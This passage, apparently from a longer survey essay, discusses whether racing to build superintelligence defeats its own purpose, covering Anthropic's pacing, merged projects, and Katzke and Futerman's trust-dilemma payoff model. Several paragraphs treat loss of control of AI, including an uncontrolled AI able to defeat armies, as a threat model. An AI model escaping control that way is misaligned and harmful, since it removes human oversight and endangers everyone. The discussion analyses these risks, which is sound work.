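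Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect on recruitment is real but thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Amodei himself writes that a company can influence the others without being first, though less strongly. That weakens the case for staying in front, because Anthropic could give up part of its lead and keep some of its influence.

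Competition for customers also gives developers an incentive to release their best models, which lets outsiders see what those models can do. Competition to reach superintelligence first could come to outweigh this incentive, for the reasons Patel gives.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the danger of a race. A merged project could spend longer on safety, but it would have no close rival that could help if it lost control of its AI. It would also concentrate power, so the people running it would need strong outside oversight.

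### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They examine the claim that the United States must build superintelligence before China because the first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage. They ask what else would follow if this claim were true, rather than trying to refute it.

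If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded, as the MAIM proposal also assumes. Secrecy would not solve this problem. If a rival's spies can get in, the rival can steal the research and keep pace, so the leader gains little by racing. Keeping the spies out would prevent the rival from catching up that way, but it may then use force instead. Strict secrecy could also drive away talented researchers, and putting the whole project in one secure place would make it easier to destroy.

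If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control would be more likely and more harmful. AI would probably have to improve very quickly to give such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a race takes money and people away from that work. The harm would be greater because an uncontrolled AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

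Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI might not protect democracy, the usual reason for wanting the United States to win. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over its enemies. A hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to limit their power.

States might still race if each expected the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman describe a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build it first if the country holds back. If the country considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race.

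They think the situation is usually better than this, because both countries would prefer that nobody raced. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

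The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 8 instead of 2, a country would have to be more than 33% confident in its rival's restraint for pausing to be the better choice. If it were above 10, racing would always be better. A government that expects to control its AI and keep the benefits will therefore see different payoffs from one that expects war or loss of control. Confidence in the rival's restraint matters just as much. Axios quotes Bessent saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and a government that is certain its rival won't pause will race even with the original payoffs.

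The argument applies less directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. They compete for customers, staff and investment as well as for superintelligence, and a small lead in those areas is valuable even if it never brings military power. A company can therefore gain from racing in the short term while most of the danger it creates falls on other people. Such a company may need a rule that makes racing less profitable, as well as trust in its rival.
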